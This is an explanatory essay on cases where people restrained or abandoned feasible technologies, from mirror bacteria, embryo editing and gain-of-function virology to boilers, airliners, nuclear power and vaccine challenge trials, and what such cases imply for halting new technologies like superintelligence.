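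People have lost very little because of the cloning bans. Cloning would have let people who produce no eggs or sperm have a genetically related child, but most of them can become parents through donors or adoption. Doctors had also hoped to use cloned embryos to grow tissue that matched a patient. Since 2007 researchers have been able to turn ordinary adult cells into stem cells for that purpose without making an embryo.

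The stop on heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit, has held less well. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Their father carried HIV, so he had tried to disable the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the girls ran the risks of editing for almost no medical gain. A third edited child was born later. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made implanting an edited or cloned embryo a specific crime. By 2020 about 75 countries prohibited heritable editing and none expressly permitted it. In the United States, Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it, but must renew the ban every year.

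Here too a safer substitute covers most medical needs. A couple at risk of passing on a disease caused by a single gene can usually create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation and choose one without the disease. This fails only when every embryo would inherit it, for example when both parents have the same recessive disorder. But choosing among embryos cannot add a protective variant that neither parent has, and some investors now see a market for adding such variants. Several American start-ups announced work on embryo editing in 2025. One of them, Preventive, raised about $30 million from backers including the heads of OpenAI and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and said it would do only laboratory research until it could show that editing was safe. In May 2025 three professional bodies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. The stop on edited births rests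 on national laws, which vary, and it has been broken at least once.

### Organisms built in mirror image

Many molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Every known organism builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" sugars. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in the opposite form. Mirror life would be an organism made entirely of reversed molecules, most plausibly a bacterium. Existing life cannot evolve into mirror life, because every molecule would have to reverse at once.

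Mirror bacteria are the clearest example of scientists proposing a limit on a technology before it exists. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues asked the world not to build them. Some of the 38 had considered making mirror bacteria a long-term goal. They estimated that the ability to do so was at least a decade away, and two of them, writing for Think Global Health, put it at 10 to 30 years.

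They first consider whether a mirror bacterium could feed itself. It could not use many natural nutrients because they have the wrong handedness. But common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and these are plentiful in many environments, including the bodies of animals. Scientists could also engineer a mirror bacterium to digest ordinary glucose.

A mirror bacterium would then meet much weaker defences than a normal germ does. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria constantly leak into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. Mirror bacteria might multiply instead, and in many species at once,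 since they would not need special adaptations to evade each host's defences.

Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread across many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people. They also doubted that containment would work. Designers could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but it might evolve to live without the nutrient, or someone else could remove the dependence on purpose. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could treat whole forests and oceans with them.

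Several scientists find the threat of mirror life too speculative. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, says that researchers are nowhere near assembling a complete set of mirror enzymes, membranes and metabolism, and that nobody knows whether such an organism would be viable or competitive outside a laboratory. Another of Cara's interviewees does not take the threat seriously at all, because no one has come close to making mirror life. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language account of the debate, British science advisers have objected that the reversed structure that would help a mirror bacterium escape immunity might also hamper some of the ways bacteria infect normal cells.

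These replies weaken the forecast of catastrophe more than the advice not to build mirror bacteria. The organism is still far off, which is a reason to decide early, while no laboratory or company depends on it. The advice can also be sound even if catastrophe is unlikely. If there were only a one in 100,000 chance that a mirror bacterium would escape and kill a billion people, the expected loss would still be 10,000 lives. Building the organism would bring little benefit, because chemists can make the useful mirror molecules without it. One signatory told Stanford University (2024) that making mirror proteins chemically carries none of these risks and has many plausible benefits. More than 20 approved medicines already contain at least one right-handed amino acid, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They include etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis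 patients that is made almost entirely of right-handed amino acids.

The sceptics' doubts matter more for the steps leading up to a mirror bacterium, where a ban would mean giving up useful research. Adamala and colleagues wanted to block the production of a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and to consider monitoring purchases of some mirror building blocks. They asked for no new limits on making individual mirror proteins and stretches of DNA for medicine and research. Scientists have not agreed on which of the earlier steps should be off limits. A mirror bacterium may also be getting closer. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, assembled from non-living parts, that copied its genome, grew and divided for a few generations. It was made of molecules of normal handedness and was not fully alive, but similar methods might one day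 work with mirror-image molecules.

Official bodies have acted unusually fast on mirror life, a danger that does not yet exist. A scientific advisory board to the UN Secretary-General called the risks "extraordinarily high" in March 2026, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. In July the United States barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. No binding worldwide ban exists, and many of the funding rules do not cover private laboratories. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) notes that preventing mirror life is proving harder than the near-agreement among experts would suggest. The stop has held so far, but nobody is yet able to make a mirror organism.

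### Dimming the sun

In solar geoengineering, aircraft would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to imitate the cooling that follows a large volcanic eruption. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, a research group that looks for technologies people have declined to use, puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year. It puts the global benefits at roughly $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, mostly from avoided warming damage.

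On those figures the benefits are between 100 and 10,000 times the direct cost. AI Impacts also allows for indirect costs, such as weaker solar power and possibly poorer crops, of up to about $100 billion a year. Even with the full amount included, the benefits would still be between 9 and 99 times the cost. But these sums leave out the harms that critics fear most, including shifts in rainfall and the rapid rebound in temperature if spraying stopped. AI Impacts considers the risks much smaller than those of continued warming. It also says large countries have not acted because researchers have not done enough work to know that the risks are small. If that is right, nobody yet knows whether the benefits would outweigh the harms.

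Scientists long avoided research on solar geoengineering, though no law stopped them. Until 2006 only one or two papers appeared each year. That year Paul Crutzen, a Nobel-winning atmospheric chemist, argued that the subject deserved study, and by 2009 more than 50 papers a year were appearing. But plans for outdoor experiments drew objections. A British project planned to test equipment by pumping water up a hose to a balloon a kilometre high, but cancelled the flight in 2012 after a patent dispute and protests from campaigners. Harvard researchers planned to release less than two kilograms of chalk dust from a balloon. In 2021 they called off a test of the balloon without the dust, in northern Sweden, after the Saami Council and environmental groups objected. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

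AI Impacts attributes these failures to most climate scientists, whose opposition to geoengineering makes funding hard to get, and to small groups of campaigners, who concentrate on the few experiments that do find money. Without field results on which to base a decision, governments do not go ahead. The amounts of dust and water in the two experiments were far too small to affect the climate. Opponents feared what would follow the experiments, and that the prospect of a cheap fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. They opposed even the first outdoor step because they did not trust governments to stop at a later one.

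Geoengineering has no cheap substitute. Cutting emissions fast enough would also prevent the damage, and remove its cause, but AI Impacts expects this to cost significantly more, and temperatures respond slowly. The halt has probably lasted because no single party loses much by it. AI Impacts estimates that one large country would gain on the order of $10 billion a year from geoengineering, a tiny share of the global benefit, and would face its neighbours' anger.

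Private companies and the British government are weakening the taboo on geoengineering experiments that held for most of the 2010s. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico and began selling "cooling credits", which led the Mexican government to announce a ban. Stardust, a company with Israeli and American roots, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles that it hopes to sell to governments. The same year, the British government's research agency ARIA committed about £57 million to a programme that includes small outdoor experiments. Tennessee and Florida, however, have banned geoengineering, and no country has tried to cool the planet in this way.

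### Making dangerous germs more dangerous

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. About half the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the virus rarely passed from person to person. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations might make it spread more easily between people, so that health authorities could watch for them. The experiments also produced viruses that might start a pandemic if they escaped. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers declared a voluntary 60-day pause on such work, which they extended to about a year. Both teams published their results during the pause.

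In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu samples in federal laboratories, the American government paused funding for work that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS viruses more harmful or easier to catch. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such proposals. By early 2019, both original laboratories had permission to resume.

The two sides could not agree on the size of the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory working with a transmissible, deadly flu for a year would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Fouchier replied that, given the precautions in his laboratory, an infected worker would pass the virus on less than once in 33 billion years. Almost no scientific benefit could justify the work if Lipsitch and Inglesby were even roughly right, but a modest benefit would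 be enough if Fouchier was right. With estimates so far apart, experts could not establish where the risk began to outweigh the benefit, and policy has followed the politics of the moment.

President Trump ordered a new stop in May 2025, and agencies suspended 40 projects that year. In July 2026 the White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy states that in some clear cases the possible gains are too small to justify the danger, and that nobody should do such research in any country, whatever the circumstances. *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a statement by the director of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of such work.

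The policy ends federal funding for experiments that could have serious consequences for society and that are likely to produce any of seven results:

- a more harmful germ
- one that escapes immunity or vaccines
- one that resists useful drugs or evades detection
- one that is more stable or spreads more easily
- one that infects new hosts or tissues
- a population that is more susceptible to the germ
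- the return of an extinct or eradicated germ

An experiment that might fall into one of these categories can go ahead only if a single independent board first concludes that it does not. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Purely computational work remains legal unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person.

The ban is not absolute. In a footnote, officials accept that some of this research will help to produce medicines and that reviewers should weigh this benefit against the harm. Agencies can also ask for a faster review in an emergency or for national security. The limit therefore depends on case-by-case judgement, and researchers cannot easily tell in advance where it lies. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*,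 that the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. Wain-Hobson, who writes for a group that campaigns against risky virology, welcomes that flexibility in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, because no list could cover every experiment that biologists may think of.

Some of the research the US has suspended has little to do with pandemics. About half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute. Agencies also halted some research on antibodies. The American Society for Microbiology warned that stopping such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (ASM (2026)).

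People disagree about how well substitutes can replace this research. Researchers can study weakened strains, attach a single protein from a dangerous virus to a harmless one, or compare the genomes of viruses from natural outbreaks. None of these methods can directly show that a complete virus has gained the ability to spread through the air. People also disagree about whether that knowledge has much practical value, since health authorities often lack the samples to watch for a given mutation and may not act if they find it.

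Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave mid-November 2026 as the policy's effective date. The suspensions continue until agencies issue their guidance and set up the new reviews. The law firm Jones Day (2026) pointed out on 17 November that a ban on privately funded work requires an act of Congress. Within twelve years, the United States has moved from a pause to permission and then to a ban. Laboratories in other countries follow their own governments' rules.

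### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists had learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. The bacterium they used most, *E. coli*, has relatives that live in the human gut. Some biologists worried that a bacterium carrying a toxin gene or tumour virus DNA might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous. The letter had no legal force, but researchers appear to have complied.

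About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) said that most of the work should go ahead, with four levels of containment matched to the estimated risk. Precautions ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating or drinking at the bench, at the lowest level, to working behind airlocks at lower air pressure than outside and showering on the way out, at the highest. The conference wanted scientists to keep deferring a few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous germs or genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that might make something harmful.

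The substitute in this case was a safer version of the same technique. Biologists at the meeting realised that they could develop bacteria unable to survive outside the laboratory and carrier DNA unable to move into other organisms. They expected these to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". Researchers could then do nearly everything they had planned, after a delay and some extra work.

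Berg and colleagues wrote that almost nobody had studied how laboratory bacteria fare outside the laboratory, or whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them there. They recommended starting with strict rules and changing them as evidence came in, and recognised that many of the hazards might prove smaller or less likely than they suspected.

That is largely what happened. The National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years. Some of the evidence for relaxing them came from tests of the feared accident. In 1979 government scientists reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. By the early 1980s the agency had exempted most routine experiments, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

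The researchers of 1974 had set limits that were too strict for most of this work, but the mistake did them little harm. They could correct it because they could test the danger on a small scale, behind barriers, with organisms they expected to be weak. A mirror bacterium would be much harder to test this way, since nobody could find out how it spreads through an ecosystem without releasing it.

California Curated's *The 1975 Asilomar Conference, Where Scientists Decided to Police Genetic Engineering* recounts that Berg later concluded that scientists could govern themselves. They had strong reasons to, since a public backlash might have led to harsher laws. In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT for several months, despite the new federal guidelines.

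The rules have become stricter on one point since Asilomar. The conference would have let scientists make dangerous germs resistant to additional antibiotics under moderate or high containment. The American policy of 2026 denies federal funding to such work if it could seriously harm society. NIH is still loosening its requirements for ordinary recombinant DNA. In August 2026 its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biological hazards in NIH-supported laboratories, including natural germs, and cut paperwork for low-risk research.

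## When has a supposed ceiling moved or proved a mistake?

Engineers made steam boilers and airliners many times safer while increasing their power and use, so a ceiling set in the early years would soon have been too low. Restraint on nuclear power and on vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers probably led to avoidable deaths, though estimates of how many differ widely. Supersonic airliners are a mixed case, because noise kept them off land routes, but high costs also kept them rare over the sea.

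### Boilers that burst

After a boiler on the steamboat Aetna exploded in New York harbour in 1824, killing 13 people, the House of Representatives considered an inquiry into outlawing high-pressure boilers, but the bill did not pass. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that between 1825 and 1860, travel on the western rivers, chiefly the Mississippi and its tributaries, grew from about 50 million person-miles a year to nearly 2.8 billion, while explosions rose only from four to six. Explosions per mile travelled fell by 97 percent and deaths per mile by 93 percent. The yearly death toll still rose, from about 30 to about 111, because so many more people travelled.

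By 1852 the rate of steamboat boiler explosions had already fallen by about 90 percent, mostly before regulation had any measurable effect. Langlois and colleagues attribute much of the decline to many small improvements by craftsmen. On early boats the main shaft drove the water pumps, so the pumps stopped at the dock while the fire kept burning. The water level then fell, the exposed metal overheated, and the boiler could burst. Separate pumps, which came into wide use shortly before 1852, kept the water flowing.

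Research helped too, though slowly. Between 1831 and 1836 the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used a federal grant to study boiler explosions, partly by blowing up test boilers in a quarry. Its researchers disproved a popular theory that water in a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. Few people on the rivers knew of these results until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

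Congress passed its first boiler safety law in 1838, but inspectors had no criteria to apply and depended on fees from the owners they inspected. The law had no measurable effect. A second law, in 1852, limited working pressure to 110 pounds per square inch and required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Over the next eight years, the explosion rate averaged little more than a third of the rate expected from the earlier trend. Other changes in those years may have contributed.

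Boilers remained dangerous for decades. In 1865 three exploded on the steamboat Sultana, and more than 1,500 people died. Factories were also installing boilers by the thousand and running them at higher pressure. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, reports that typical pressure rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, and that more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s. Explosions killed 259 Americans in 1880 alone, according to insurers' records in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*.

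In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state adopted rules for boilers, and in 1914 ASME produced a national code, although some manufacturers opposed limits on pressure. Forty-nine states and every Canadian province have since written parts of it into law. ACHR News (2002) reported that boilers and other pressure vessels killed 12 people in 2001, when the country had nearly six times its 1880 population. Large modern power stations run boilers at more than 3,000 pounds per square inch. Low water, the old cause of explosions at the docks, was still among the leading causes of failure in the 1990s, according to National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997).

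### Safer airliners

The first jet airliner, the British Comet, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954. Investigators put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate thousands of flights, until the metal split. The test showed that repeated pressurisation had weakened the cabin, and later designers built stronger ones.

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jets into four generations. The rates below are ten-year averages as of 2025 for the two newest generations, and as of the end of each generation's period of heavy use for the two older ones.

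| Generation | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| First, from 1952 | Early jets with dials and gauges | 2.45 |
| Second, from 1964 | Better autopilots | 1.11 |
| Third, from 1980 | Electronic displays and terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| Fourth, from 1988 | Computers that keep the plane within safe limits | 0.04 |

The rate fell by 98 percent from the first generation to the fourth, more than the cut needed to justify even the last step in the five-step example. Manufacturers designed many of the improvements to prevent particular kinds of accident. Crashes into the ground by planes under full control fell by 87 percent between the second and third generations, and crashes after a loss of control fell by 91 percent between the third and fourth. Better training and regulation also contributed to the decline.

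Over the same period, the number of flights grew from 1.8 million in 1965 to 35.2 million in 2025. Total harm has also fallen in recent years, unlike on the steamboats. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) finds about half as many fatal accidents in 2016–2025 as in the decade before, despite 22 percent more departures. A passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to MIT News.

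Both manufacturers' figures for 2025 leave out Air India Flight 171, which crashed in June and killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet classified the cause. The omission makes the year look somewhat safer than it was. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, includes the crash and counts 394 deaths on board in 2025, twice the five-year average. Even so, the fatal accident rate it reports fell from one in 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one in 5.6 million in 2021–2025. IATA also found that governments had completed only 63 percent of the accident reports due for 2019 to 2023, so airlines are missing some of the lessons from those accidents.

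### Supersonic airliners

Airliners have become safer but not faster. Most cruise at about the same speed as jets did in 1960, although engineers have built some that flew at twice the speed of sound.

The United States began a supersonic airliner programme in 1963. The following year the government tested public tolerance by flying military jets over Oklahoma City, producing about eight sonic booms a day for six months. Roughly a quarter of residents told interviewers they could not learn to live with the noise. Congress ended funding for the airliner in March 1971, after the government spent about a billion dollars. Opponents objected to the cost, the booms, the noise near airports and possible damage to the ozone layer. In April 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land.

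Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. It burned roughly as much fuel on the crossing as a jumbo jet carrying four times as many people. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, before the American ban took effect and before that year's oil crisis. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. British Airways later made an operating profit on them, but British and French taxpayers had paid for their development.

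The ocean routes help separate the possible reasons for this failure. Airlines were free to fly at supersonic speed over the Atlantic, yet almost none bought the plane, so the limit there was cost. Over land the limit was noise, which closed those routes and left manufacturers a smaller market over which to spread their costs. Danger mattered least. One fatal crash in roughly 90,000 flights is a poor record compared with other jets, but that crash, which killed 113 people near Paris, happened in July 2000, after airlines had been refusing to buy Concorde for 27 years.

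The limit on noise may now be moving. In early 2025 the American company Boom flew a small test plane faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. At speeds up to about 1.3 times that of sound, the atmosphere can bend the shock waves back upwards before they reach the ground. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the overland ban and replace it with a noise standard. The ban limited speed regardless of noise, so manufacturers had little to gain from building a quiet plane. In October 2025 NASA first flew its X-59, whose long, thin shape should soften the boom. But a quieter boom would not cut fuel costs, and no company currently flies passengers faster than sound.

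### Nuclear power

Nuclear power kills far fewer people per unit of electricity than gas or coal. AI Impacts uses estimates of 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour for nuclear power, 3 for gas and 25 for coal. A terawatt-hour is about what 100,000 American homes use in a year. Most of the deaths from fossil fuels come from air pollution, while most of the deaths attributed to nuclear power come from the evacuation around Fukushima. Perrow's test put nuclear power among the technologies to abandon, but it gives little weight to the steady deaths caused by an alternative.

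Three accidents shaped opinion about nuclear power. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 caused no detectable deaths. The Chernobyl explosion of 1986 killed about 30 people within months and will probably cause several thousand deaths from cancer. Italians then voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy had closed all its plants by 1990. An earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in 2011, and Japan's government has confirmed one death from radiation there. After the accident, Germany decided to close all its reactors, and it shut the last in April 2023.

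AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the loss to countries that resisted nuclear power at 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. For the United States, it assumes that nuclear power replaces another fuel for a fifth of the country's electricity, or about 800 terawatt-hours a year. That would avoid about 2,000 deaths a year if it replaced gas and 20,000 if it replaced coal. For Germany, it cites an estimate that closing half the reactors caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The closures also added $3.4 billion a year in operating and climate costs, against $0.2 billion gained from less waste and a lower risk of accidents.

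The upper American figure is probably too high for today, since coal plants there have become much cleaner. All these estimates depend on how much nuclear power a country would have built without the restraint, and critics argue that nuclear power would have been too expensive anyway. No American reactor that started construction between 1978 and 2013 has been finished, a gap that began before the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities had been cancelling orders for years because interest rates were high and electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had forecast. The Three Mile Island reactor that was not involved in the accident later ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money.

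But fear and cost are hard to separate, because safety rules raised costs. Reactors started in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those started in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. AI Impacts blames this largely on regulators, who kept tightening the rules and sometimes changed them during construction. It notes that South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. Construction makes up about 80 percent of the price of nuclear electricity, so at Korean costs an American price of $150 per megawatt-hour would fall to $60, roughly the price of electricity from gas. France never turned against nuclear power, yet its newest reactor came online in 2024, twelve years late and at about four times its original budget. Regulation therefore explains part of the cost, and probably less of it in recent projects.

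Restraint on nuclear power did considerable harm but did not cause a disaster. In 1973 American officials expected nuclear plants to supply 56 percent of the country's electricity by 2000, but the share has stayed near 20 percent. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that the restraint probably slowed economic growth, but that other industries kept advancing. The Tony Blair Institute, which favours nuclear power, estimates that continuing to build plants rapidly would have avoided 28.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1991, or 3.1 percent of emissions from energy.

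Several governments have since changed course. In May 2025 President Trump set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050, and Belgium repealed its law phasing out nuclear power. In January 2026 Fukushima's owner restarted a reactor for the first time since the disaster. The owner of the surviving reactor at Three Mile Island plans to reopen it in 2027, and Microsoft has agreed to buy its power. Taiwan, however, closed its last reactor in May 2025.

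Demand from AI companies accounts for much of the renewed American interest in nuclear power. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) says these companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, although a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. The institute also objects that governments are lowering safety standards to speed up the work. Reactors may now look worthwhile only because buyers want the electricity more, so the revival doesn't prove that the earlier restraint was a mistake.

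### Infecting volunteers to test vaccines

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and wait for some of them to catch the disease. In a human challenge trial, they infect volunteers on purpose, so they need far fewer people and can finish in about two months. From 1954 to 1971, researchers ran hepatitis challenge trials on mentally disabled children at the Willowbrook School in New York. Abuses like this led Congress to create ethics boards in 1974. The boards have since approved dozens of challenge trials, for diseases including malaria, cholera and dengue.

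During the COVID-19 pandemic, a campaign group found 38,000 people willing to take part in a challenge trial. British researchers infected the first volunteers in March 2021, after regulators had already approved several vaccines. AI Impacts (2023) estimates that if researchers had been ready by July 2020, a two-month challenge trial could have replaced the four-month trials that drug companies ran. Those two months would have saved 90,000 to 110,000 American lives, based on the 1.1 to 1.4 million lost over 25 months of the pandemic. A more reckless plan, exposing volunteers directly to sick patients from March 2020, would have saved six months and 260,000 to 340,000 American lives. AI Impacts estimates the worldwide loss at 100,000 to 1 million lives and $1 trillion to $10 trillion.

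These figures assume that a vaccine two months earlier would have prevented two average months of deaths, but many people died after vaccines were available. AI Impacts also compares American deaths in the first and second years of the pandemic, which differ by about 10,000 a month. By that method, a vaccine two months earlier would have saved 20,000 American lives, and one six months earlier 60,000. AI Impacts considers both methods likely to understate the gain, but their estimates differ by a factor of about five.

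The July timetable is also doubtful. Scientists identified the virus only in January 2020, six months earlier, and preparing a challenge trial usually takes 12 to 18 months, or about eight at best. Exposing volunteers to patients would have avoided most of the preparation, but researchers could not have controlled the dose of virus, and doctors had no proven treatment to offer. AI Impacts concedes that companies might not have made vaccine doses quickly enough to use the time saved, and that a rushed process might have put people off the vaccine. Trials in young, healthy volunteers also show little about how well a vaccine protects old people, who accounted for most of the deaths.

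The case for challenge trials holds despite these objections, because few people would have faced the risk and all of them would have chosen to. COVID-19 killed perhaps one in 10,000 infected people in their twenties, so a trial that infected a hundred people of that age would have had about a 1 percent chance of causing a death. If the trial had brought vaccines forward by one day, it would probably have saved hundreds of lives. AI Impacts blames the delay on the incentives of ethics boards, which are criticized for approving a harmful study but get little credit for approving a useful one.

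### Failures that people could learn from

When a boiler bursts or a plane crashes, the failure is obvious and kills a limited number of people in one place. ASME describes the consequences of nineteenth-century boiler failures as "locally focused". Engineers can then examine the wreckage, correct the design and try again. Even after Chernobyl spread radioactive material across Europe, engineers could still modify the other reactors of its type. A challenge trial is safer than any of these, because doctors watch every volunteer and can stop the trial at the first sign of serious harm.

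Engineers also learn faster when failures are frequent. Steamboat builders saw several explosions a year, and airlines have collected faults and near misses from millions of flights. Reactor designers have had only three famous accidents to learn from in about seventy years.

Visible failures do not always lead people to the right conclusion. Crashes and explosions led to better planes and boilers, but reactor accidents led some countries to burn more coal. Coal smoke has killed far more people than reactor accidents have, but it has caused less alarm because nobody can identify which deaths it caused.

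Some people who want to stop the development of superintelligence accept most of this record. *Are you anti-technology?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a 2025 book calling for such a halt, supports nuclear energy and challenge trials. It says people should be free to risk their own lives, and it also accepts some harm to bystanders, such as the lung cancer caused by London's coal smoke during industrialisation. It opposes superintelligence because building it would risk the whole human species, and a failure could leave nobody alive to learn from it.

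## What do the past cases prove about a new technology?

The past cases show that people can give up a feasible technology because they fear the harm it might do. They do not show how often people manage this, or whether they stop at the right point. Many of the cases show only that governments and companies abandon technologies they no longer find worthwhile.

When people stop developing a technology, they usually lose the chance to learn whether its risks would have outweighed its rewards. Nobody found out how far the fallout from a 1,000-megaton bomb would drift, so no one can check whether the officials who hesitated over it were right. Recombinant DNA is an exception, because researchers resumed the work and found it safer than they had feared.

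One clear case, such as the American decision to give up biological weapons, is enough to prove that restraint is possible. To predict what people will do about a new technology, we would need to know what share of all dangerous but feasible steps people have declined to take, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

### Did danger cause the stop?

Suppose a new weapon would cost 7 to build and benefit its owner by 10 more than the next best weapon. If the owner also expects it to harm its own side by 5, building it means a net loss of 2. Without that harm it would mean a net gain of 3, so the danger is the reason to stop. Now suppose a rival design cuts the benefit to 4. The weapon is then not worth building even if it is perfectly safe. Officials may still talk about the danger, but the project would have ended even without it because the rival design made the weapon redundant.

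The test of whether danger stopped a technology is whether work would have continued if the danger had disappeared and nothing else had changed. Historians cannot run that experiment, but sometimes a case comes close. Concorde, for example, sold poorly even for ocean routes, where noise mattered little. The timing of a decision is also evidence. The Pentagon cancelled its nuclear ramjet when ballistic missiles could do the same job, although the reactor had been just as dirty when the project began. Private papers are better evidence than speeches, as the American debate over very large bombs shows. If people resume the work once somebody sees a profit in it, as several companies have with embryo editing, fear was probably not the only thing holding them back.

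These methods work badly when danger raises the cost, as it did for the nuclear-powered bomber, which needed heavy shielding. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes a slower version of this problem. The cost of a new technology normally falls by a constant fraction each time the total amount built doubles. Nuclear plants seem to have followed this pattern until about 1970. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of new plants, so builders lost the chance to learn how to make them cheaply. If costs fall by 20 percent with each doubling, an industry that misses four doublings ends up with costs about 2.4 times as high as they would have been. A historian looking back decades later sees a technology that was too expensive to compete, and may conclude that fear had little to do with it.

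### Forgotten cases and chosen ones

Maas argues in Verfassungsblog that technologies nobody built are easy to forget. Few people now know that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon, or that a Soviet committee rejected an early national computer network. Maas thinks his survey may undercount such cases because it covers only those with public records.

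Maas's survey is good evidence that not every possible technology is inevitable, but it gives little idea of how reliably danger stops one. Some of the delays it covers happened because nobody had thought of the idea. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. Electric cars lost the American market in the early 1900s partly because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have arrived decades late because early funding went to a different approach. By Maas's own account, genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure explains only a few cases.

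People who want to halt a technology have a reason to collect past successes. If an advocate lists thirty technologies that people gave up out of fear, readers can't tell from the list whether there were sixty attempts or three thousand. Some successes are also false, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which seemed to be working better in the early 1980s than it was because the Soviet programme was secret. Others have not failed yet. A list drawn up in 2025 would have counted the treaty limits on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces as a lasting achievement, but they lapsed a year later.

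### The disaster that leaves no historians

History books can't describe a technology that killed everyone, because no one would be left to write them. If many worlds each developed twenty frightening inventions, and each invention had a 10 percent chance of wiping out the inhabitants, only about 12 percent of the worlds would survive all twenty. Historians in those worlds would find no extinctions in their records, just as they would if the inventions had been harmless.

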